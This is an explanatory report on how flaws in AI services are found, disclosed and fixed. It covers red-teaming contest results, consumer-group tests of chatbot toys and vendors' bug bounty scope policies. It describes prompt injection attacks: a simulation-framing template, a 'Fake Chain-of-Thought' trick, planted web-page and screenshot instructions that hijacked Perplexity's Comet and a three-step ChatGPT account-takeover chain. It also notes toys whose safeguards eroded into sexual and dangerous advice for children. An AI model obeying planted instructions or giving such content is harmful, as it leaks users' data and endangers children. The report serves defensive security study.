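Zou, Lin and colleagues report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) that entrants in the spring contest broke every model on every type of target behaviour. Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Gray Swan paid prizes to 161 people.

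In the late 2025 contest, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Any one malicious email in real use would be less likely to succeed, because entrants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which an ordinary attacker would have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But an assistant may read thousands of outside documents a day, and an attacker needs only one of them to work.

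Contests are good at showing which weaknesses companies share. Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks on all the models, and those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the others, depending on the model. One template, which persuades the model that it is inside a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A company that tests only its own model cannot see that a weakness is shared. Skill is also unevenly spread among participants. Gray Swan's analysis found five such reusable templates, and in four of them a single person wrote all the attacks. Without those four people, the contest would have made the same models look safer.

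Neither contest could find a flaw in a service, such as a leaking chat database or an open console, because the entrants attacked models inside simulated surroundings. A later round moves closer to real products. Reflection AI, an AI developer whose model Beam is taking part, writes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that Gray Swan repeated the late 2025 contest in several rounds during 2026, up to August, and then opened a three-week bounty against "production agent harnesses", the software that companies ship around their models.

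The companies get most of the data. Gray Swan gives each laboratory the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, and gives the full set to the UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. The public gets the test environment and 95 attacks on the open-weight model Qwen, none of which worked on a closed model. Withholding the rest is sensible, because criminals could use a published attack on a live assistant, but it leaves everyone else relying on summaries. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the co-authors of the results. They reported weaknesses in their own companies' models, but outsiders cannot recalculate the figures.

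It is hard to say how much the companies changed because of the contests. OpenAI trains an in-house model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections, and uses GPT-Red's attacks to train the models it releases. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios on a copy of Gray Swan's contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target, while human entrants succeeded in only a small share of them. This is the best evidence so far that a company can outdo outsiders at finding prompt injections. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-Red, because GPT-5.1 was included only in the final wave of the human contest and received fewer attempts than the other models.

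An early version of GPT-Red also found a trick that Help Net Security calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", in which planted text imitates the model's own reasoning. It worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, and OpenAI has since reduced that to below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside entrants in the spring 2025 contest had already used the trick on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in the late 2025 contest it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. OpenAI had sponsored the contests, so it may have known to look for the trick.

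Google's models have improved too. In late 2026 Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI risks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection best, failing within 15 attacks in 2.3% of cases, while Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed in 94.3%. The 2.3% isn't comparable with the earlier 8.5%, which was the contest's rate per attempt, but Google has moved from last place to first. The gap between models also matters for small companies, which may build a consumer product on an open model without a red team of their own.

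### Consumer groups and incident records

Consumer groups test a product by using it as a customer might. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, has published an annual report on dangerous toys for four decades. For *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), published in November, its researchers tested four toys with built-in chatbots. Some discussed sexual topics in depth or offered advice on where a child could find matches or knives. The worst was Kumma, a plush bear made by the company FoloToy. Combs (2025) reported that it gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and talked about sexually explicit subjects in conversations that lasted more than ten minutes.

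As with Phillips's companion bots, none of this required breaking into a system, and a security team that searched Kumma's code might have found nothing to fix.

PIRG got results by an unusual route, through the company that supplied the toy's AI model and could cut off the toy maker. According to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies one day after PIRG's report appeared, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling Kumma. Combs reports that FoloToy changed the toy after an internal safety audit. By December it was back on sale, and PIRG found that it no longer explained matches or sexual kinks. It is less encouraging that OpenAI already had these rules but enforced them only after a consumer group published its findings.

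PIRG tested seven toys for the 2026 edition of "Trouble in Toyland". A PIRG associate told CBS News in *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping* that all seven gave some information about where to find dangerous household objects, and that two gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. Two toys, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, became sexually explicit. Their makers market both toys for children as young as three.

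The most useful finding is that both toys treated the tester as a child at first but gradually stopped doing so. R.J. Cross, a co-author of the report, said in KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that the bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40. The panda also retained earlier conversations, and switching it off and on did not restore its safeguards. A younger child could therefore pick up the toy after an older sibling had weakened its safeguards. A quick check before launch, with a few dozen forbidden questions, would miss this.

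The 2026 tests also allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Kumma and the robot Miko 3 had improved, and parents can now turn off Miko 3's chatbot, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk*. The Alilo bunny failed for the second year running. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the listings for the toys that PIRG had flagged, although in Denver7's *Are AI toys safe for kids?* Amazon said only that it had taken some products down to review the claims. So publicity has led some makers to improve their toys, and where it did not, retailers stepped in, at least for now.

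These tests cannot measure how often a real child would hear such things. Adults did the testing, and Cross acknowledged that it took extended questioning to get past the safeguards. Seven toys are also a small sample of a growing market. The testers could see very little of what happens to the recordings. Cross said that a child's words go to one company and typically several, which are "maybe storing" them.

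Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that rates media for families, found that 27% of the AI toy outputs it tested were unsuitable for children, including content on self-harm. It also criticised toys that encourage emotional attachment and then limit free use to 30 hours a month, which is a business decision rather than a defect. Its January 2026 assessment links to Bondu, Grem and Miko. Two weeks later, Thacker and Margolis publicly disclosed that Bondu's console was open. They found this by trying the login page, whereas Common Sense Media had been examining what the toys said.

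Consumer groups mostly find harm to people rather than software defects. PIRG's 2026 results include a partial exception, a toy called Ropet Kamomo whose built-in camera took pictures unexpectedly even in its mode for minors, which sounds like an ordinary defect. The remedy these groups want is sometimes larger than a repair. Cross told ConsumerAffairs' *Toy safety concerns are changing* that talking companion toys for young children are not a good use of chatbots at all. Rachel Franz of the child-advocacy group Fairplay argued in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) that such toys displace human contact and play. A toy maker could fix every flaw in its product and still not satisfy either of them. The evidence for developmental harm is open to question because the toys are so new, but a security team would not test for that harm.

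Public incident records collect such cases. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which catalogues harms involving AI and relies largely on published reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a similar monitor. It lists the Bondu leak under 29 January 2026, the day Thacker published. The summary is AI-generated, and the OECD warns that entries do not represent its official views. Incident records suit cases like Kumma's because they describe what happened to people, whereas a CVE identifier refers to a defect in a product. But records that depend on publicity miss flaws that nobody noticed or that a company quietly fixed, so they are a poor guide to how many flaws exist.

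### How many flaws remain

Two separate searches of the same service are enough to estimate how many flaws nobody has found. Biologists use the same method to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch another batch. If a large share of the second batch is marked, the first catch must have included a large share of all the fish.

Suppose a company's staff find 60 flaws in a year, outside researchers find 30, and 20 of these are on both lists. The company caught 20 of the outsiders' 30, or two-thirds. If it is equally good at finding all the other flaws, its 60 finds are two-thirds of the total, and the total is

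60 × 30 / 20 = 90

Together the two groups found 60 + 30 − 20 = 70 different flaws, so about 20 remain. This estimate is sensitive to the overlap. With 25 shared finds, the total would be 72 and 7 would remain, while with 15 the total would be 120 and 45 would remain.

The weak point is the assumption that a flaw which outsiders found is no easier for the company to find than any other. In practice some flaws are conspicuous and others obscure, and both groups find more of the conspicuous ones. Suppose a service really has 150 flaws, and that within each type the two groups search independently:

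| | Flaws | Company finds | Outsiders find | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 50 | 40 | 20 | 16 |
| Obscure | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 150 | 60 | 30 | 18 |

The formula gives 60 × 30 / 18 = 100. The two groups have found 72 different flaws, so a company using this method would believe that 28 remained when there were 78. More generally, if the true number is N, the formula tends towards N / (1 + r), where r is the covariance between the two groups' chances of finding a given flaw, divided by the product of their average chances. Here r is 0.5. Whenever both groups tend to find and miss the same flaws, r is positive and the estimate is too low. The formula also leaves out flaws that neither group could ever find, because they don't affect either list.

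Staff and outsiders could plausibly miss the same flaws in consumer AI services. The redis-py leak depended on a request being cancelled at just the wrong moment, which is hard to spot in the code and hard to trigger from outside. Both groups also increasingly search with the same few AI models, which will tend to miss the same things. The groups influence each other too. If outsiders' attacks end up in a company's training data and its own tester then rediscovers them, the two sets of findings overlap more and the estimate of undiscovered flaws shrinks, even though nobody has searched any further.

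The formula can also overestimate the total. If a company read its own code and a consumer group tested AI teddy bears by talking to them, their lists of flaws would barely overlap and the formula would give an enormous total. It makes sense only when both groups are looking for the same kind of flaw and those flaws can be counted. Prompt injections are hard to count. The results of the late 2025 contest could be counted as 8,648 successful attacks or as 27 strategies. For nearly every model, the number of successes rose in a roughly straight line with the number of attempts and showed no sign of levelling off.

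For ordinary vulnerabilities, the method would give at least a rough minimum, but it needs both lists, and outsiders have only their own. They learn of an overlap when the company tells them, as OpenAI told Check Point about the DNS route. OpenAI's published duplicate rate of 37% does not separate flaws that outsiders reported from those that its own agents found more than once. For the contests, the UK institute and CAISI hold attack data on every company's models, and CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own security measurements. No outside body has similar data on flaws in the services themselves. A company could publish the three totals for each kind of flaw without describing any individual flaw.

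## How one report became a fix in ChatGPT

An outside researcher's discovery protects users only after the company fixes the flaw. Parameter Labs, a security company's research team, has published enough about one discovery to trace it from the first clue to the fix. In October 2026 the team found that if a signed-in user opened a specially made ChatGPT link, the link's creator could take control of the user's account.

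### Three weaknesses, each tolerable alone

ChatGPT users can publish a conversation as a link. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) explains how the team made a conversation that ran its own code in the browser of anyone who opened the link. The research started with the preview feature, whose sandbox isolates a previewed page from the rest of ChatGPT but still lets it send messages to the ChatGPT page around it. Many websites rely on such messages, which are safe as long as the receiving code checks who sent them.

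One piece of receiving code made no such check. It belonged to MathLive, a free library for displaying and typing mathematics that ChatGPT's graphs rely on. MathLive has its own on-screen keyboard, and once a conversation contained a graph, the library accepted messages about the keyboard from anyone. A message could supply a new keyboard layout containing web code, which MathLive inserted into the main ChatGPT page.

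The last obstacle was ChatGPT's content security policy, a list that tells the browser where it may load scripts from. The policy blocked scripts written into the page itself, but it allowed scripts from a well-known outside website that the researchers could get to return a script of their choosing. Their code then ran as if OpenAI had written it. It could list the reader's conversations, send private ones to an outside server and act as the reader in the account.

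None of these weaknesses was much use to an attacker alone. The preview gave a stranger a page inside the conversation from which to send messages, but code listened for those messages only when there was a graph. The trusted outside site was useful only to someone who had already got code into the main page. Three organisations had made the choices involved, so a reviewer who looked at only one product would have missed the attack.

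OpenAI could still have spotted the MathLive problem. The library used to check where messages came from, but its maker switched that check off by default in March 2023. The release notes, which the software-security company Socket reproduces, describe the earlier setting as "more secure" and explain how to restore it. According to MathLive's *Mathfield Changelog*, a contributor changed the keyboard's message handling in April 2026 to stop an endless loop, but the unsafe default stayed. But a large service uses many libraries, and its engineers could easily miss one line in three-year-old notes about a keyboard.

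### From report to fix

Infobae and RBC-Ukraine give the same main dates. The German site KIberblick, which used AI to help produce its article, is the only source for the events of 13 and 22–23 October.

| Date | Who acted | What they did | What could have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October | Parameter Labs | Found a route from a keyboard message into the main page | An attacker could have found it first |
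| 18 October | Parameter Labs | Reported it through OpenAI's bug bounty | OpenAI could have ignored or rejected the report |
| 21 October | OpenAI | Reproduced the attack and raised its priority from P2 to P1, the highest | Staff could have failed to reproduce it, or left it at P2 |
| 22–23 October | OpenAI | Repaired one of ChatGPT's two web versions and tightened the list of script sources | OpenAI could have closed the report with the other version still open |
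| 26 October | OpenAI | Finished both repairs, closed the report and paid $5,000 | The fix could have blocked only the demonstrated attack |
| 28 October | Parameter Labs | Published | Publishing earlier would have given attackers a working method |
| 31 October | MathLive's maker | Made the keyboard accept messages only from its own site by default | Other sites could have kept using the old version |

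Parameter strengthened its report by reducing what the victim had to do. The first working attack required the victim to connect an app that the researchers controlled, which few strangers would do. The next version used a file attached to a conversation, but the graph and MathLive's listener disappeared when the researchers shared that conversation. They then put a graph and a preview into one ordinary conversation. At first the reader had to click on the preview, but later it opened by itself. A flaw that needs only an opened link deserves a higher priority than one that requires the victim to connect an app, so this extra work probably helped.

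The automatic version worked in all three of Goyal's recorded attempts on a separate account, so OpenAI's staff could confirm it in minutes. Other reports are much harder to check. In Bugcrowd's *URGENT*, posted on the platform that hosts OpenAI's bounty, researcher Adam Uzonyi describes an ordinary ChatGPT session that returned detailed information from outside his own account and uploads. He suggests that shared servers or a document-retrieval system may have mixed up customers' data, but he could not inspect those systems to find out. Language models also invent convincing details, so a triage team has to work out whether such an answer is a leak. Uzonyi says his report also received a P1 rating.

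OpenAI took eight days to repair two web applications, which is quick, but it has been much quicker. The Hacker News (2026) describes how three researchers at the security firm Hacktron started with a bug in the software that runs OpenAI's help forum, took over several OpenAI employees' accounts and reached an internal code repository. According to Hacktron, OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the report. OpenAI had an obvious reason to hurry because the researchers had already reached its code, and the repair may have been simpler.

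Removing any one of the three weaknesses would have stopped Parameter's attack. OpenAI changed both the script list and the two web versions, which was sensible because a later attacker could combine a remaining weakness with something new. OpenAI had already repaired the preview feature once, after Check Point's pop-up escape in September.

The remaining weak point was the timing of publication. By 28 October ChatGPT's users were safe, but Goyal's article described how to exploit MathLive's old default, which was still in place for every other site that used the library. Those sites were in danger only if they also displayed pages made by strangers, and their owners could have changed the setting themselves. Even so, attackers could read the method for at least three days before a safer release was available. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, neither praised nor criticised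 either side's timing and objected only to the reward, which he thought "a bit cheap".

### Comet, where the fix fell short

Comet is a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, with an assistant that can read pages and act for the user. In July 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, found that Comet followed instructions contained in a web page when the user asked for a summary. Thurrott's *Brave Discovers Security Vulnerability in Perplexity Comet* describes the demonstration, in which the attacker obtained the victim's email address and a one-time password and took over the victim's Perplexity account.

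Brave's timeline, as Swipe Insight summarises it, starts much like OpenAI's. Brave reported the flaw on 25 July, and Perplexity had a first fix in place on 27 July. The next day, Brave found the fix incomplete and sent more details. On 11 August it warned Perplexity that it would publish. The flaw seemed to be closed on 13 August, and Brave published on 20 August. Further tests then showed that the attack still partly worked, so Brave reported it again.

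Both companies had followed the usual steps, but attackers could read about a flaw that had not been fixed. Thurrott, relying on Brave's announcement, reported that Brave had confirmed the patch, so someone who read only that report would have thought Comet was safe.

Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, write that Brave was building the same ability into its own assistant, Leo, so Brave stood to gain from a story about an unsafe competitor. Building a similar product also gave its staff a reason to understand the problem. Readers don't have to trust Brave to accept the finding, because Perplexity changed its product in response, and the programmer Willison (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, called the finding unsurprising. Brave's interest is a better reason to question its emphasis, such as which competitors it chose to test first.

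Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) reports that Comet also followed instructions that a person would not notice in a screenshot. Brave told Perplexity on 1 October and published the post on 21 October. The post also covers Fellou, another AI browser, whose maker had received a report two months earlier. Sahib, who runs privacy and security at Brave, argues in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that these findings prove the whole industry has the problem.

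### Why a model's weakness stays open

MathLive's fix is a rule that limits who may send a message, whatever the message contains, so its author did not have to anticipate every attack. Perplexity had no equivalent rule. Willison quotes Brave's explanation that Comet passed part of the web page to its language model "without distinguishing" it from the user's request. Labelling the page's text would have helped only partly, for the reasons David C gave.

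Testing the fix is also harder than it is for a code flaw. If an attack on a code flaw worked every time before the fix and fails several times after it, the tester can be fairly sure that this particular attack no longer works. But a model's answers vary between attempts. If a planted instruction still succeeded once in 50 tries after a fix, a researcher who tried it ten times would have about an 82% chance (0.98^10) of seeing only failures. Showing with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1% takes about 300 failures in a row, since 0.99^300 is just under 5%. That result covers only one wording on one version of the model.

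Companies therefore need protection that holds when the model is fooled. ToolsLib lists several of the remedies that Brave proposed:

- The browser compares each action with what the user asked for. This would catch an assistant that opens the user's email when the user wanted a summary of a news page. If another language model makes the comparison, planted text may fool that model too, so it is safer to show it only the user's request and the proposed action.
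- The user confirms sensitive actions, such as sending an email. Ordinary code can enforce this whatever the planted text contains. But people who see many such requests start approving them without reading, and the browser's maker has to decide in advance which actions are sensitive. In Brave's demonstration, reading a one-time password mattered as much as sending anything.
- The assistant browses in a separate mode with few permissions. It cannot read the user's inbox if it is not signed in. This protects the user best of the three, but the assistant also cannot do the jobs that need an account, including booking the flight that Brave uses as its example.

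Sahib says OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas, so the Comet report may have protected users of a browser that Brave had not tested. OpenAI's later resignation-email test showed that prompt injection could still succeed against Atlas.

Closing one route for stolen data also helps, until an attacker finds another. OpenAI told Radware that it had fixed ShadowLeak on 3 September 2025, according to MyBroadband's *ChatGPT security flaw could have let hackers steal Gmail data*. By December Radware had found another prompt injection attack on ChatGPT, this time through the feature that connects it to other apps. Some versions of the attack needed no click from the victim, and some could spread to other people. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that OpenAI patched it on 16 December.

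### After the fix

Fixes to ordinary code need retesting too. In 2023 a researcher found that a caching system, which stores copies of web responses to save time, could keep a copy of a victim's private ChatGPT data where an attacker could fetch it. OpenAI fixed this, but a second researcher, Ayoub Fathi, found a way around the fix. SecurityWeek reports that he could read conversation titles and full chats, and that he then helped OpenAI close the remaining gaps.

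MathLive also needed a second fix, for an unrelated flaw that let mathematical text insert code into a page. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54705* (2026) explains that the first patch cleaned up two kinds of command but missed the ones that display plain text. A later release cleaned that text too. These second attempts differ from Perplexity's because the programmers could list and check every place where untrusted text entered the page.

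The company then has to decide what to tell its users. An attack like Parameter's is harder to trace than the 2023 redis-py leak, because the malicious code ran inside the victim's own signed-in session and used the same interfaces as ChatGPT's website. In the logs, the theft would look much like the victim opening old chats. OpenAI could search for shared conversations built like Parameter's and check which accounts had opened them, but a victim's employer could not. Pascal Geenens, Radware's director of threat research, said of ShadowLeak that a company with a compromised account "wouldn't even know information was leaving".

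A useful notice would give the period of exposure, the data at risk and the result of the log search, including any period the logs no longer cover. Users who heard about the shared-link flaw from the press received mostly general advice. Infobae suggested they delete old shared links and open unfamiliar ones in a private window without signing in.

### Why hosted flaws often have no number

The CVE system developed around software that customers install. An administrator looks up the CVE number, checks whether the installed version is affected and updates it. This works for MathLive's cross-site scripting flaw. OSV's *mathlive's Lack of Escaping of HTML allows for XSS* (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2026-54705, names the affected versions and gives 0.110.0 as the fixed release, so the owner of a website that uses MathLive can check its version and update it.

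Flaws in LibreChat, a free imitation of ChatGPT that people can run on their own servers, also get CVE identifiers. One slightly resembled Parameter's, since an attacker could plant a tracker in a chat and share the link. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66450* (2025) rates its severity 8.6 out of 10 and lists version 0.8.1 as the fix.

Customers usually have no version number to check or update to install when ChatGPT itself has a flaw, so companies have seen little reason to request an identifier. The finder may assign its own instead. The security firm Tenable discovered that a link could contain a question that ChatGPT submitted as soon as the victim clicked. *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* records this flaw in Tenable's own catalogue, with a rating of high. Other firms' catalogues use different numbers, and some finders have none.

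Without a shared number, flaws are hard to count and to tell apart, as the confusion between Check Point's and Parameter's preview flaws showed.

In June 2024, Microsoft's Security Response Center announced in *Toward greater transparency* that it would start issuing CVE identifiers for critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to act. The best-known AI example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found that an attacker could email planted instructions to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. When the user later asked Copilot about something else, it could read the email, follow the instructions and leak internal data without the user clicking anything. As in Parameter's attack, the last step went through addresses that the site already trusted.

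Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers before Aim published its findings in June 2025, and said that no customers had been affected. Copilot is mainly a product for organisations, whose security staff track CVE identifiers, so EchoLeak's identifier had an audience that one for a companion app would lack. The identifier covers only the route that Microsoft closed. The model can still treat an email's text as an instruction, and the next working attack would need a new identifier.

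A fair argument against numbering every flaw is that administrators already receive more alerts than they can read, and a notice about a flaw that someone else has fixed only adds to them. Microsoft's limit to critical flaws is a reasonable compromise, but Microsoft judges which of its own flaws are critical. OpenAI will make the same judgement for its planned page of vulnerabilities.

### Does disclosure speed up repairs?

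Most of the statistical evidence comes from installed software in the 2000s. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), the economist Ashish Arora and three co-authors studied how quickly vendors released patches before and after flaws became public. They used records from the security site SecurityFocus and from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and vendors. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects released patches faster than companies that kept their code private.

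As a hypothetical example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch on each day that a flaw stayed secret, half of such flaws would still be open after about 69 days. At 2.5% a day, half would still be open after about 27 days.

In a 2008 theoretical paper, *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu argued that a vendor typically patches later than would be best for everyone because, as with security spending, it does not bear all of its customers' losses. In their model, a shorter deadline can lead the vendor to patch sooner.

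Disclosure also carried a risk of more attacks. In a 2006 study of attack data, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found that attacks jumped when a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, then declined. Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw, and many customers take weeks to install it.

A hosted service mostly avoids that problem. OpenAI's fix reached every ChatGPT user at the same time, so Goyal's article two days later put none of them at risk. The case for publishing after a fix is therefore stronger for hosted services than for installed software, except where other sites use the same component, as they did with MathLive.

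Publishing a flaw before it is fixed is in one respect more dangerous with a hosted service than with installed programs, because users of the service, like the owners of Energize Lab's robot, can only stop using it. But the company can switch off a feature within hours, which a vendor of installed programs could not do on its customers' machines. Public pressure might therefore work faster on a chatbot company than it did on the vendors in Arora's data.

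Whether disclosure speeds up repairs to hosted services is hard to measure. Arora's team could look up when each flaw became known and when its patch came out. For hosted services, those dates are usually public only if an outsider found the flaw and wrote about it, so a study would miss the flaws that companies fixed quietly. It would also include many large companies that respond to reports. OpenAI took eight days to fix the flaw Parameter found and less than one to fix Hacktron's, so a public deadline could have saved little time. Any large effect of disclosure on speed is more likely to appear at companies that do not answer finders, such as 302.ai and Energize Lab.

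A deadline can make a company patch a prompt injection vulnerability sooner without making the patch better. Perplexity released its first patch in two days.

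## Which flaws companies agree to hear about

Perplexity patched Comet quickly because it accepted that Brave had found a flaw. If a company instead replies that the behaviour is intended or that its programme does not cover it, the report does not lead to a fix. Much of what outsiders can achieve therefore depends on a policy's scope, meaning the products and flaws it accepts reports about. Companies mostly agree on scope for faults in ordinary code but disagree about faults in a model.

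### The policies of 264 vendors

The broadest evidence comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a University of Edinburgh study of the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. The companies came from lists that the market-research firm Gartner keeps in nine categories, including generative AI apps, coding assistants and data-science platforms. Gartner's customers use the lists to decide what to buy, so Gartner has a commercial reason to keep them complete. But companion apps and talking toys have no category of their own. The researchers warn that their results may not hold for small vendors that build on someone else's model. A preliminary look suggested that such vendors had not yet written rules about AI flaws.

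For each company, the researchers searched the main bounty platforms, the web, the company's own site and its security.txt file, a standard file that lists a website's security contact. They found 168 policies or contact addresses, but only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws. The researchers split the relevant text into 422 passages. Two of them separately labelled the same 100 passages, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.816, where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means complete agreement. One researcher then labelled the rest.

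The study covers only what companies publish. Ten vendors ran private programmes whose rules only invited researchers could read, and outsiders could not see how much internal testing any vendor did. The study tracked policy changes until August 2025.

One study found no reporting channel, not even an email address, at 96 AI companies (36%). Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the other 21 companies gave only a contact address. Model developers did best. Only 8% had no channel, and 48% mentioned AI, compared with 18% of all vendors. Among data-science platforms, 68% had no channel.

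The 48 policies that mention AI named 140 flaws as accepted or excluded. The main types were:

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken security property, such as access to another customer's data | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
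| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (an invented answer) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Some of these counts are so small that one more company accepting jailbreaks would raise that share from 27% to 36%. The first row combines six properties and counts a vendor once for each one it lists. The paper gives slightly different percentages for harmful output and hallucination in different places, and the table follows the paper's counts.

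Companies also choose whether to mention a flaw at all. A company that receives many jailbreak reports has a strong reason to state that it does not want them, while a company that has never received one may not have thought about it. The 27% therefore describes 11 policies and is weak evidence of how the other 253 companies would answer. The high figure for broken security properties is more convincing, because companies have agreed for decades that such flaws belong in these programmes.

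### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. They call the 46 vendors that explain how to report AI flaws proactive. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports and usually describe what a good one contains. Another 29, such as Apple and Amazon, just add AI products or AI flaws to their existing lists. The last eight send AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing. At the time, this group included OpenAI and Brave. Brave's policy did not count "AI misuse" or "issues with models" as valid vulnerabilities, but it is unclear whether Brave would have applied that exclusion to an attack like the one it demonstrated on Comet.

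The largest group is the 115 silent vendors, which accept reports but do not mention AI. One of them, Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had nonetheless fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code on a user's machine. A silent vendor may therefore still fix AI flaws, but a researcher cannot know in advance which reports will count. For 49 of these vendors, the platform that hosts their programme includes a category for AI flaws on its reporting form, whether or not the vendor wants such reports.

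Of the 103 restrictive vendors, seven refuse AI reports outright, as Tripadvisor did when it declared attacks on its AI systems ineligible. The other 96 have no reporting channel, and most have probably never considered whether to accept AI reports. Calling them restrictive describes the researcher's experience well, but it makes deliberate refusal look more common than it is. The profiles also imply that 53 vendors mention AI, five more than the study's count elsewhere, but the difference is too small to matter.

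The researchers conclude that vendors addressed AI flaws later than academics did, and later than the first public incidents. They found a much shorter delay for prompt injection and jailbreaks, partly because they date a prompt injection policy from Asana, which makes work-management software, to 2020 (March in one passage, June in another). That date is probably wrong, since the term "prompt injection" came into use only in 2022. The broader finding doesn't depend on it, because updates became frequent in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared.

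### What the largest companies accept now

OpenAI has changed its rules the most since the study ended. When it launched its security bounty in 2023, it excluded model safety issues because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as TechTarget reported. A copy of the rules from November 2025 contains the same sentence and excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and anything else about the content of answers, unless the report also shows a security effect that staff can verify directly. OpenAI directs researchers to a separate form for these excluded issues.

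In March 2026 OpenAI opened a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts reports of prompt injection in which an attacker's text hijacks someone else's agent and makes it do harm or leak information, if the attack works at least half the time. It also accepts reports of agents doing other things that could cause "plausible and material harm". Staff can move reports between the two programmes. Jailbreaks remain outside both programmes. OpenAI handles the most dangerous ones in private campaigns, and has since made its biology campaign a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6. The changes OpenAI announced in November 2026 concern rewards, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

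Anthropic makes a similar division. In May 2026 it closed its older disclosure programme and moved reports into a public bounty (Anthropic, 2026). The bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks researchers to report by email instead. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a separate programme in which accepted applicants look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a wide range of questions. It covers only those that extract detailed information about biological threats. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement and need permission to reveal even a repaired jailbreak, so the public learns little from the programme.

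Scope lists can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic's public rules exclude "account takeovers", with a note that this includes brute-force attacks on other people's accounts. Taken literally, that would rule out a reward for something like Parameter Labs' ChatGPT attack. Anthropic more likely means that researchers should not break into strangers' accounts, but a researcher would want to know which reading is correct before spending two weeks on a flaw.

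In October 2025 Google started a separate bounty program for AI flaws. It pays for attacks that make one of Google's AI products act on a victim's account or leak a victim's data. It doesn't cover jailbreaks or wrong answers, which users can report through the products' feedback buttons. A planted instruction qualifies if it does something serious, but may not if it only changes what the assistant tells its user.

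The other three companies' rules are less clear or older. In November 2024 Microsoft excluded wrong or offensive answers from the bounty for its Copilot assistant, along with prompt injection that affects only the attacker, which implies that an injection affecting someone else could qualify. The Edinburgh study places Meta among the active supporters and notes that Meta excludes what "cannot consistently be reproduced". In a contact file valid until June 2026, xAI directed reports of prompt injection and jailbreaks to a safety team's email address, and reports of flaws in its products to its bounty on the platform HackerOne.

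xAI's division puts prompt injection on the safety side, where OpenAI's newer programme also has it, though OpenAI pays for it. An email address is at least an improvement on xAI's earlier response. In December 2024 a researcher who had spent weeks explaining how planted text could make xAI's chatbot Grok leak data learned that xAI had closed every report as "Informational", as Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, recounts. The researcher then published.

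Companies can also accept and pay for a report without publicly treating the flaw as a vulnerability. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how Aonan Guan used prompt injection to steal passwords and similar secrets through the three companies' coding agents. All three paid him, Microsoft through its subsidiary GitHub, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier, so people running older versions had no warning. This outcome is likely for ChatGPT too, because under its CVE policy OpenAI generally assigns no identifier to flaws on its own servers and excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations entirely.

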